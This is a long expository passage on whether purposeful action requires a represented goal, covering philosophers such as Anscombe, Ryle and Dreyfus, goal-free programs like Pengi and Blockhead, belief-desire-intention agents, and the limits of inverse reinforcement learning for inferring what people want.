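Bratman could accept almost everything that happened on the walk to the subway. All of these writers expect people to start with a partial plan and fill in the rest as they go, and Suchman's Trukese navigator has the sort of settled aim that Bratman calls an intention. But Agre and Chapman believe that everyday routines are orderly independently of any plan or other representation of them, whereas Bratman thinks much of the order in people's lives comes from their commitments.

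One way to compare the two explanations is to change the commitment or the situation and keep the other fixed. If her sister cancels on Thursday, the woman will probably stay at work on Friday, even though the bus and the restaurant are unchanged. If instead the bus is not running, she will probably find another way into town. Her commitment therefore explains where she is at one o'clock, although the situation explains how she got there.

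Agre and Chapman have a stronger case when nobody has made an arrangement. The Californian shoppers picked up more than half of their items without difficulty, and they probably had not decided on each one beforehand. Lave describes how a shopper who happens to notice some cheap unbranded goods may start checking that aisle on every trip. Her route then has a new regular stop, although she may never have intended to add one. She presumably first went there to save money, but seeing the aisle may now be enough to make her stop.

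The photocopier example requires both explanations. The words on the screen and the shape of the machine explain why people kept opening and closing the same part, but not why they went on trying to copy the document when they could have walked away. They presumably went on because they had agreed to help Suchman with her study.

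## Whether purposeful action requires a represented goal

The people at Suchman's photocopier may not have been thinking about their agreement to help her while they opened and closed the lid. Philosophers disagree about whether an action can have a purpose when the person has no goal in mind. Some of their arguments are about what words such as "intentional" mean, and others are about what goes on in people's heads.

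### Causes and the question "why?"

Davidson's case for goals rests on examples such as Larry's trip to the barber. As Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Davidson found only causation to connect an action to the reason for it, so a better account of that connection would weaken his argument.

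Davidson later showed that a desire can cause what someone does without the person doing it on purpose. A climber is holding another man on a rope and realizes that letting go would rid him of the weight and the danger. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose. For an action to be purposeful, the desire has to cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

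Butterfill compares two accounts of reasons for acting, using the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. On accounts like Davidson's, Sarah's liking for lilies is one of his reasons only if he has it in mind as a reason. On a simplified version of Ruth Millikan's account, it is his reason if such gifts have worked before because people liked the flowers, and if that success explains why he is buying some now, even if he has no idea why lilies should help. Both accounts assume that Ashwin intends to cheer Sarah up, and disagree only about how he comes to use lilies for that goal.

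Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) counts an action as intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. This test does not mention causes. The question does not apply if the person can honestly answer, "I didn't know I was doing that." In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, a man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is refilling the house's supply.

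Anscombe argued that when we call an action intentional, we are not mentioning any extra feature it had when it was performed. So a woman who wipes egg off the stove need not have told herself anything first. If asked why she was doing it, she could say straight away that she didn't want the egg to burn on, without having to watch herself and guess. As Frey (2023) points out, this test depends on what people know about their own actions. It does not require them to have consulted a goal beforehand.

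Anscombe also accepted "for no particular reason" as an answer to "Why are you doing that?", so people can doodle intentionally without any further purpose. But she thought that if nobody ever gave any other answer, neither the question nor intentional action would exist. Some actions must therefore have a purpose, though her argument does not establish how many.

Choice blindness is a problem for using the test to find out why a person acted. The man who said he liked the earrings had a ready answer to "why?", but his answer could not have been the reason for his choice. To find out what did influence him, we need something like Davidson's account of reasons as causes.

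### Ryle's regress

In a 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently only if they first consider how to act. He repeated the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers, intelligently, how to do it.
2. Considering is also something people do well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer could call to mind a recipe instead of anything useful.
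3. To consider the matter intelligently, he must therefore first consider how to consider it.
4. That earlier step needs another before it, and so on without end, so nobody could ever start.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compared this to borrowing. If nobody had any money to begin with, nobody could get a loan.

He made a similar argument about applying knowledge. A weak chess player could learn every maxim of the game by heart from a strong one and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position. Another maxim about when to use the others would raise the same problem. The walkers who had to work out what counted as "the first right" also needed this ability to apply what they knew.

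Ryle agreed that people often plan before they act. It is less clear that anyone ever held the view he attacked. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett thinks this view is a mistake that few people manage to avoid, even though everyone laughs at it once somebody points it out.

The regress disproves the claim that all intelligent action needs prior deliberation, but it is a much weaker argument against the claim that purposeful action needs a represented goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle was arguing about whether people must consider instructions, such as recipes, to guide what they do. Someone can have a goal in mind without having any instructions for reaching it. People may also retrieve goals without deliberating about which one to retrieve. Altmann and Trafton's simulation used whichever goal was most active, and it solved the Tower of Hanoi without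 a regress.

### Skill and a felt tension

Dreyfus offered a positive account of how people could manage without goals. He drew on Heidegger, who thought that people absorbed in a task deal with their tools without thinking about them, and on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who wrote about the body's role in perception. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996), Dreyfus argues that a familiar situation "solicits" a response, meaning that a person feels drawn to act. A chair solicits sitting only from people who have learned to sit on chairs. He developed the argument in *Intelligence without representation* (2002):

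1. Beginners follow rules, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour. With practice, they learn to recognize more and more situations, and eventually each situation calls up a suitable response directly.
2. An expert who responds in ways that have worked before will achieve the same objectives as before, without having them in mind.
3. What the expert feels is a tension when something is slightly off, and the next movement relieves it. A good tennis player feels her arm going up to meet the ball.
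4. She can sense that she is getting closer to the best position without knowing what that position is.
5. Her stroke can therefore succeed or fail even though she has no representation of what would count as success.

Dreyfus admits that the fourth step sounds like magic. In the children's game "hot and cold", the searcher does not know where the hidden object is, but the person giving the clues does. Dreyfus thinks the neuroscientist Walter Freeman explained how a brain could find the right movement without anyone who already knows it. On Freeman's theory, past successes and failures shape a landscape of possible brain states, and activity tends to move downhill in it. The slope steers the player towards the right movement without representing the lowest point.

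Dreyfus also describes a demonstration with Julio Kaplan, a former junior chess champion. Kaplan had to add numbers presented at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus concludes that Kaplan played strategically without time to make plans. That seems likely, but Kaplan would still have remembered that he wanted to win.

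Many of Dreyfus's examples have the same weakness. Air Force psychologists tracked the eyes of flight instructors in a simulator and found that the instructors did not scan their instruments in the order they taught. The instructors didn't know this, so they could not have been aiming to follow the order they actually used. But they could still have been aiming to keep the plane level. Similarly, a tennis player may not know the angle of her racket and still be trying to put the ball in the far corner.

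Merleau-Ponty compared skilled movement to a soap bubble, which becomes round because each bit of soap responds to the forces next to it. Nothing in the film represents a sphere. But a bubble cannot take a different shape when that would be more useful. If a tennis player's opponent falls over in the far corner, the player will probably try to hit the ball elsewhere, even if she has practised hitting to that corner for years. Dreyfus could reply that the fall changes the situation and so solicits a different shot. We could test this by changing only what she wants, for example by asking her before a match to let her nephew win. If she played worse from the first point, in a way she had never practised, it would be much less plausible that she was only repeating what had worked before.

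### Acts done out of emotion

Rosalind Hursthouse argued in 1991 that some intentional actions serve no purpose. People kick tables in anger, jump for joy, or gouge out the eyes in a photograph of someone they hate. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) summarizes her view as holding that people do not do these things for a reason, and that emotion explains them better than a desire paired with a belief. Someone who attacks a photograph need not believe that doing so will hurt the person in it.

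Defenders of Davidson's account, such as Michael Smith, reply that she wants to gouge out the eyes and believes that this is how to do it. This gives her a desire and a belief, but hardly explains why anyone would want such a thing. Scarantino and Nielsen think some of these actions do pursue a goal that comes with the emotion. Anger, for instance, brings a general goal of attacking someone, which the angry person may turn into the more specific goal of hitting him with a bottle.

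Two of Hursthouse's examples are looking for scissors to damage a photograph properly and kicking a table on the way out of a room. The person looking for scissors has an outcome in mind and is comparing ways to bring it about, while the person kicking the table may be doing neither. Kicking the table is therefore a better example of intentional action without a represented goal, and one example is enough to show that such action is possible.

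### What experts think about

John McDowell accepts that experts often act without deliberating but denies that they act without concepts. He argues that a person who catches a frisbee does so intentionally and knows that she is catching it. A dog may move in much the same way without that understanding. In his view, concepts can shape what people do without a separate step of thinking.

In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), Dreyfus objects to McDowell's claim that an adult's skilled coping is "permeated with mindedness". He argues that if absorbed skill already involved concepts, paying attention to them should do no harm, but experts who monitor their own actions become merely competent. His example is Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who became unable to make easy throws to first base when he had time to think, although he could still make harder throws in a hurry. McDowell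 replies that Knoblauch had started to think about how his arm should move instead of about getting the ball to first base.

Neither of them has to claim that Knoblauch consulted a goal before each throw. McDowell's claim is closer to Anscombe's test, since a player who can say what he is doing while he does it satisfies both. So a critic could agree with McDowell that concepts are always involved and still hold that people rarely consult goals.

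Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing and perform better for it. The usual evidence against her comes from experiments such as one by Sian Beilock and colleagues in 2002, in which experienced footballers dribbled more slowly when they had to report which side of their foot had last touched the ball than when they had to listen for a word. Montero objects that footballers do not normally attend to the side of their foot, so the experiment shows only that an unfamiliar kind of attention slows them down.

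Dreyfus claimed that excellent players can play chess at five to ten seconds a move without getting seriously worse. But in 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones, so thinking time evidently helps even them. Montero also relies on what dancers and athletes say about their own performances. This is weaker evidence, because the flight instructors were experts too and were wrong about where they looked. The same weakness applies when Dreyfus quotes the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he sometimes passed the ball before realizing that he had.

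Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, propose a layered account in which both sides are partly right. People use thought to keep track of the situation and set the direction, while automatic processes fill in the details of the movement. A driver might decide to overtake a lorry while steering automatically. She needs more thought in difficult conditions than in easy ones.

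Christensen and Bicknell support this kind of account in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* with the case of a learner mountain biker who had to cope with a major change of equipment and technique. The rider solved fairly complicated problems while moving. They think the adjustments were too large to be automatic, but too fast and complex for deliberate thought as older theories describe it. Because the study covers only one learner, it can't show how often experienced riders do the same.

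On the layered account, a tennis player might think "keep her on the backhand" once in a rally, then play each stroke without consulting a goal. Dreyfus could accept this for a player who faces an unfamiliar situation, since he thinks people deliberate when their skill fails them. The disagreement is about how much people think when everything is going well.

### Goals as a way of predicting people

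Dennett's account of goals seems to make much of this dispute unnecessary. In "True Believers" (1981), he describes a way to predict what something will do. We treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and wants. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and goals.

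He imagines a Martian who can predict everything from physics but has never heard of goals. The Martian and a human watch a woman take a phone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks her husband to pick up wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the movements of an enormous number of particles, and is amazed that the human could predict it without doing so.

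Dennett considers the objection that a lectern stays where it is, just as we would predict if it wanted to. He replies that supposing it wants to stay does not help us predict anything, because we already expected it to stay there.

If we can predict that the woman in the kitchen will find another pan when the first one is dirty, and get bread when the eggs have gone bad, then on Dennett's account she has the goal of eating breakfast, whether or not she is thinking about it.

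Dennett's account doesn't address whether a person consulted a goal, which is a question about how her brain produced the behaviour. If she has well-trained habits, the intentional stance can predict her actions for years. It fails when, for example, she no longer likes coffee but still reaches for the tin, and then we need to know about her habits to explain why.

### Chapman's reversal

On Meaningness, Chapman argues that we should start with everyday competence, or "reasonableness", and explain formal rationality, such as choosing actions that satisfy a stated goal, as a specialised use of it. He thinks philosophers and AI researchers have wrongly started with formal rationality and treated everyday thinking as a poor approximation to it. He takes his approach from ethnomethodologists, who call it respecification, and credits Heidegger with proposing it first.

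In practice, this means replacing some philosophical problems with ordinary ones. Chapman asks what someone could say over the phone to help another person find the right screws on an engine, rather than how words can refer to things at all. Similarly, we can ask what people do with a goal when they have one, rather than how goals control action in general. The dieter with the cottage cheese had an exact target, but reached it by using a chopping board and judging by eye.

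Ryle made a similar point about rules when he said that Izaak Walton could write down maxims for anglers only because people already knew how to fish. Both arguments make it plausible that people need everyday skills before they can use explicit rules and goals. But those skills could also involve goals. The person on the phone is trying throughout the call to get somebody to loosen the right screws, and will try another description if the first fails.

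Chapman also claims that "manipulating representations and making decisions are not mainly how reasonableness works". This does not follow from the reversal, because we cannot infer how often two things happen from the order in which we should explain them.

### Possible or usual

Some of these arguments don't depend on statistics. Ryle's regress shows that not all intelligent action can follow from prior deliberation, however much people deliberate. If Hursthouse is right about even one case of someone kicking a table, then some intentional actions have no further purpose. If Freeman's theory is coherent, a brain could guide a movement to an end it does not represent. Davidson and Anscombe give conditions for acting for a reason or intentionally, but they don't establish how many of the woman's actions before work meet those conditions.

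The claims that matter most to the critics are about what usually happens. Dreyfus writes that an expert normally does not calculate, and Christensen and colleagues suggest that thought contributes to almost all skilled action. A few striking cases, such as Kaplan's chess and the mountain biker, cannot support either claim because we do not know how typical they are.

To find out, researchers would have to randomly sample what people do in a day, as the phone surveys of habits did, and then test each action by devaluing its outcome, as experimenters do with rats. Devaluing food pellets is fairly easy, but devaluing the outcome of hanging up a coat or answering a colleague is much harder.

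## Programs that choose actions without a stored goal

It is hard to find out whether a person consulted a goal, but a programmer can list everything a program stores. In the 1980s, a few AI researchers wrote programs that stored no goal but behaved much as if they were pursuing one.

Programs that choose actions without a stored goal were a reaction against planners descended from the General Problem Solver, which searched for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps and 10 billion sequences of ten. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take a millisecond to check all the three-step sequences and nearly three hours to check all the ten-step ones. Good planners skip most of the possibilities, but nobody has found a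 way to do so that works on every problem.

The world can also change during the search. In the late 1960s, researchers at SRI in California built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its movements. Agre quotes its designers as saying that making a new plan after every step would take too much work. They gave Shakey a separate program that could skip a step if something else had already achieved its purpose, repeat a step that had failed, or call for a new plan. But *Incremental Planning* points out that finding a new plan can take as long as finding the first. The world may have changed again by the time the new plan is ready.

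### Deciding again at every moment

Agre wanted a machine to decide afresh what to do at every moment. Agre thought this was feasible, although it seems to take even more computation than replanning, because daily life is so routine that the reasons for acting hardly change from one moment to the next. The first of the two programs in Agre's thesis recorded the reasons for each new conclusion it reached. A network of simple logic gates then drew the same conclusion whenever those reasons held. Someone who works out how to flip a pancake on a camping trip would similarly record the pancake, the spatula and the flick of the wrist, but not the mosquitoes, and so could reuse the idea at home.

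A record can also include exceptions. The woman at the stove might have one for wiping up egg that applies when some is running down the side and she has a cloth, unless the pan is smoking. If the pan starts to smoke, she stops wiping without having to cancel a plan. Agre called this a running argument, because some records support an action, others count against it, and the machine decides between them again at every moment.

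Agre says little about where new conclusions come from. The gates also had no good way to handle variables, so a record about one cup would not apply to another.

### How Pengi kills a bee

Pengi, the second program, dealt with the problem of variables. Chapman wrote it to play a video game, and *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes its behavior as "apparently planful". The player moves a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees chase it. Bees can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking a cube into it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube into it. The bees tend to fly towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a detailed plan soon goes wrong.

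Pengi represents things by their role in what it is doing, such as "the bee I am attacking" or "the ice cube I am kicking". Agre calls this deictic representation. A conventional planner would instead give each object a name, such as BEE-34, and keep track of where it was. If a different bee becomes the one to attack, Pengi applies the same gates to it. The drawback is that Pengi can't keep track of one particular bee among many, though Agre doubts that human players can either.

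Pengi's visual system has six markers that it can place on objects and that then move with them. About twenty visual operations place or compare these markers. For example, one operation puts a marker on a moving object near another marker, and a second tests whether two markers are in line. The results go to a few hundred logic gates, which control the next visual operations and the joystick. The gates' only memory is that they also receive the previous moment's results.

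Suppose there is an ice cube above and to the right of the penguin, and a bee further to the right, level with the cube. Pengi kills the bee as follows:

1. It has kept one marker on the penguin since the game began.
2. A second marker jumps between nearby moving objects. When it lands on a bee that is closer than the current target, a third marker moves there too, and this bee becomes "the bee I am attacking".
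3. A fourth marker jumps between nearby ice cubes until it finds a suitable one. The cube must be still, with nothing between it and the bee, and the bee must not be about to reach it first.
4. The penguin is not yet level with the cube, so one rule proposes moving up. No other rule objects, and the joystick goes up.
5. Once the penguin is level with the cube, that rule no longer applies, and another proposes moving right.
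6. When the penguin is next to the cube, a third rule proposes kicking, and the cube slides into the bee.

Pengi doesn't store this sequence. It checks all the rules at every moment, so if another bee comes too close at step 5, a different rule makes the penguin run away. The penguin may return to the cube afterwards if that is still worth doing. *Situated Activity*, a set of lecture notes by Spector, gives a simpler example with two rules: the penguin runs away when chased, and it kicks through any wall in the way. A penguin with these rules will alternate between running and kicking, as if it were following a program with a loop, although neither rule includes repetition.

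When rules conflict, the programmer decides which ones override others. Agre found it harder to settle conflicts over the visual operations, because Pengi often needs the same operation for three purposes at once. It might need to check whether a bee is near one cube and whether the penguin is near another. While its markers are in use for an attack, a different bee can approach unnoticed and sting the penguin, and Agre often lost the game the same way.

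Pengi can look ahead without a plan. If no cube is in line with a bee, Pengi can kick one so that it stops against another cube, in line with the bee. To check whether this will work, Pengi slides a marker across the empty squares to see what the moving cube would hit. After the first kick, it attacks with that cube because the cube is now in line with a bee, not because the attack is the second step of a plan.

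According to Agre, Pengi won from time to time and played slightly better than he did, but not as well as Chapman, an expert. Agre gives no win rate. Pengi also never had to recognize a bee in an image, because its visual system read the positions of objects from the game's own data. Pengi is still good evidence that a machine can behave in a flexible and apparently planned way without storing a plan or a goal. It is much weaker evidence about people, and Agre accepts that it "certainly proves nothing about making breakfast".

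### Robots built in layers

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, applied a similar idea to robots. In his 1986 design, the lowest layer of control keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards places it can see in the distance. Each layer connects sensors to movement and works without the layers above it, though a higher layer can override a lower one.

Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built a robot called Herbert that collected empty drink cans from offices. One part of Herbert drove up to a can and stopped, without sending the arm any signal that there was a can to pick up. The arm began to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. If someone put a can in its hand, Herbert took it as if it had found the can itself. Herbert acted on opportunities in the way the critics describe, but only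 on those its designers had anticipated.

### Too many situations to list?

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed the "universal plan", which stores a response for every possible situation. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such a plan would usually be impossibly large, and counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan.

Suppose a machine has three sensors, each of which is on or off, and must decide whether to kick. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. It could kick or not kick in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible universal plans. With *n* sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ plans. Ginsberg then counts how many different circuits anyone could build from a given number of gates. If there are fewer circuits than plans, most plans need more gates. His formula gives these results for a single yes-or-no decision:

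| Sensors | Situations | Gates that most universal plans need, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 20 million |

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the same argument would prove vision impossible, since an image with thousands of pixels has far more possible states than any brain could list. The calculation applies to an arbitrary set of responses, but real tasks have structure. A rule such as "kick if a bee is in line, the path is clear and the cube is next to me" needs only two gates, whether the machine has three sensors or 30. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill add that agents maintain some of this structure themselves. The woman in the kitchen may always hang the cloth in the same place so that she never has to search for it.

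Ginsberg's example of a task too complex for a universal plan was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", since the blocks can start in more than 362,880 arrangements. In one day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks. It finds a block with the right letter, moves whatever is on top of it to the table, puts the block in place and goes on to the next letter. Blockhead needed only 152 gates for its decisions, and it solved a problem with 45 blocks, which has about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements. It can ignore nearly all the differences between these arrangements because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way.

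Blockhead shows that a huge number of situations doesn't always require a huge circuit. However, its 152 gates don't include its visual system, which can find a given letter anywhere in the scene. Ginsberg had already complained that Nils Nilsson solved the same puzzle by inventing sensors for it, such as one that detected how much of "fruitcake" was complete. This complaint has less force against Chapman, whose visual operations would be useful for many other tasks. Blockhead also uses its markers to track its progress, so it is not a universal plan as Ginsberg defines it, where the current sensor readings alone determine the action.

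The task was also easier than it looked. Gupta and Nau showed in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991) that moving every misplaced block to the table and then building the stacks never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves. Blockhead uses much the same method. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, so with every known method the work grows explosively in the worst cases.

Jonsson and Bäckström also proved, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, that for some problems any small, fast universal plan would miss solutions in some solvable cases, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The result rules out any method that is both small and fast, so it doesn't show that planners are better. A planner can be small, but it will sometimes be very slow.

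The two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended stored responses as a way to save time by using more storage space. Ginsberg replied by distinguishing systems with a response to every situation from systems that mainly store the results of earlier planning. The second kind resembles a person who works out a route to a new job and then follows it out of habit.

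In Ginsberg's best example, someone is stacking blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a few attempts, the person might carry both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom until the tower is finished. The person can invent a new method because they still want the tower when the usual method fails. Chapman admits that Pengi can't cope with some kinds of new situation and doesn't improve with practice. A goal therefore seems most useful when no familiar response is available.

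### Symbols without goals

Another objection was that these programs were less radical than their authors believed. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that stands for something, such as an object or a movement. It need not be a word or something a person is aware of. They argue that when a driver follows a left bend without thinking, one symbol stands for the road curving left and another for turning left. They consider even an affordance to be a symbol in the head, not something people perceive directly.

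By this definition, Pengi clearly uses symbols. One of its wires is on when a bee is in line with a cube, and another makes the penguin kick. Clancey (1993), replying in the same journal, rejected the idea that processes in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols people create. Agre had already answered a related objection, that Pengi's gates amount to a plan and its markers to variables. He said people could use "plan" and "variable" that way, but only by making the words so broad that they would be almost useless.

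Vera and Simon use "plan" broadly. Suchman had written that someone who plans a canoe route through rapids abandons the plan on entering them. Vera and Simon reply that a good plan includes ways to recover from mistakes, and that most plans are strategies for choosing each action in light of what is happening. Pengi's rules would nearly count as a plan in that sense.

The dispute over symbols is less relevant to whether action needs goals. Vera and Simon accept that people often act without planning, when a symbol for something they see triggers a symbol for a movement. A machine can therefore use symbols throughout without any of them representing a goal.

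### Where Pengi's purpose lies

Pengi represents a bee as "the bee I am attacking", so its representation of the game includes some purpose. But the phrase describes what Pengi is doing, not a result that it could compare options against. Agre and Chapman wanted the penguin to win and chose rules that would help it do so, much as evolution gave people a liking for fat without their knowing why.

Agre denies that this makes Pengi inferior to a planner, because programmers also tell planners how to break goals into subgoals and what each action does. In his view, neither kind of program understands what it is doing. That seems right, but Pengi and a planner would respond differently if their users wanted something else. Suppose a new version of the game took away points for every dead bee. Someone could adapt a planner by changing only its goal, and a human player would only need to hear about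 the new rule. Pengi would go on killing bees until somebody rewired it, so its behavior is habitual by the laboratory test.

### Agents that commit to goals

Other researchers gave their programs explicit goals but tried to avoid constant planning. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, developed at SRI in the 1980s, became the model for belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent stores beliefs about the world, goals it could pursue, and intentions, which are the goals and plans it has committed to. It usually picks a partial plan from a library and fills in the details as it goes, the way Bratman thought people do.

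Suppose a delivery robot has the goal of taking a parcel upstairs. It commits to a plan that uses the lift, and works out how to reach the lift when it needs to go there. If the lift is broken, it still has the goal and can look for another plan, such as using the ramp. Agre described work of this kind as a search for an acceptable combination of planning and reacting. Chapman thought that joining a conventional planner to a reactive system would combine "the worst features of both approaches".

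An agent that commits to goals has to decide how often to reconsider them. Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simulated agent on a grid where holes appeared and disappeared at random. The agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before reconsidering its goal, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one second and planning takes two. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 2 + 10 = 12 seconds. A cautious agent, which plans before each step, takes 10 × 3 = 30 seconds. If the hole lasts for 20 seconds, only the bold agent scores. If it disappears after four seconds, the bold agent keeps walking for another eight seconds, while the cautious one finds out at its next step.

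Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and that cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast, provided planning did not take too long. Bold agents also did better if they reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as their target vanishing or a closer hole appearing. This supports Bratman's claim that a good policy about when to reconsider can save effort. The results also give his critics some support, since in a fast enough world the best agents were those that took least notice of their earlier decisions. The experiments don't show how often people should reconsider, because everything the agent could want was worth points on the same scale.

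### Learned policies

Since then, researchers have replaced many hand-written rules with policies that a program learns from reward. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described a neural network that learned to play 49 Atari games from the images on the screen, with no stored plan and no separate description of the goal. Unlike Pengi, it processed real images and improved with practice. Researchers also kept using planning, often combined with learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go at a rating of about 3,055 when it followed its trained network alone and about 5,185 when it also searched ahead, which is consistent with Ginsberg's view that extra thinking at the time of action is worthwhile. Ginsberg also saw no reason to think that a circuit of reasonable size could hold good responses to chess positions, but in 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270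 million adjustable numbers that reached grandmaster level in fast online chess without searching ahead. Other learned policies take a goal as an input, as language-model agents do when a user gives them a task, so one trained network can pursue many goals without rewiring.

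## What behaviour reveals about what people want

A machine that can pursue many goals still needs someone to give it one, and people often can't state their goals exactly. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat a complaint by Paul Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would train a robot to "clean a table or scramble an egg".

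One solution is for the program to work out what people want by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, that would explain their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy that earns it. But if people often act on cues and habits, or if the wording of a question affects their answers, the program may mistake these responses for signs of what they want.

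### From choices to preferences

Most programs of this kind assume that people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes slip. The probability of an action *a* is proportional to

exp(β · Q(a))

Here Q(a) is what the action is worth to the person, including its later consequences. It is not the value a habit learner has cached, which may be out of date. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best action. When one action is worth 1 unit more than another, a person with β = 1 takes it about 2.7 times as often, and a person with β = 3 takes it about 20 times as often.

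Suppose a man has fifty idle moments a day. He checks his phone in forty of them and looks out of the window in the other ten. The ratio is four to one, so β times the difference in value is ln 4 = 1.39. He also picks a Thai restaurant over an Italian one three times out of five, which gives ln 1.5 = 0.41. If β is the same in both cases, the program infers that he prefers his phone to the window more than three times as strongly as he prefers Thai food to Italian. A machine designed to please him might then send him more notifications.

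A habit model fits the data equally well. In this model, when he is idle and can see his phone, he checks it four times out of five, regardless of what he gains from it. Both models predict forty checks a day, so counting checks for another month would not distinguish them.

The usual model does allow for mistakes, but only random ones, which tend to cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated mistakes distort the inference. If the man makes the same mistake every day, the program counts each repetition as further evidence that he wants to make it.

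β itself causes less trouble. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that behaviour in this model depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. The order of his preferences stays the same. The comparison with restaurants is less safe, because he may take more care over dinner than over an idle moment.

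None of this matters if a program only has to imitate someone, which *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes from finding out what the person wants. The method can also work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But travellers usually want to get where they are going, so a route is unusually good evidence of a preference.

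### The same behaviour, opposite wants

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all their biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Different pairs of R and p can produce the same policy, just as different pairs of numbers multiply to 12, so the observer can't work out what the person wants from the policy alone.

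The man's forty checks fit all of these explanations:

- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he is good at getting what he wants.
- He wants the exact opposite, and he reliably does what he least wants.
- He wants nothing at all and simply behaves this way.
- He wants to see urgent messages and otherwise be left in peace, but a habit gets in the way.

Most people would find the last one the most plausible. Watching him for longer cannot establish it, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation, including a devaluation test. Making the phone dull would show whether his checking depends on what he finds there, but the observer would still have to assume that he wants the things he checks for, rather than being drawn to what he wants to avoid.

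Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour. The first three contain little else, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. The fourth, sensible explanation also has to specify which checks are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer, but they don't prove it. Even if they are wrong, reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible explanation gives an opposite one of about the same length.

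People nevertheless often guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the man who always does what he least wants. To rule out the man who wants every one of his forty checks, we need a further assumption, such as that what he says after some thought is better evidence of what he wants than what he does in an idle moment.

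Looking at how someone reached a decision may also help us infer what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a poker hand that only four tens can beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she used the cards or Bob's manner to decide. To do the same with a brain, we would first have to know which activity represented the cards.

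### Scrolling for longer than one wants

Companies that recommend posts and videos face this problem on a large scale, since they mostly see what people click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these companies to a host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

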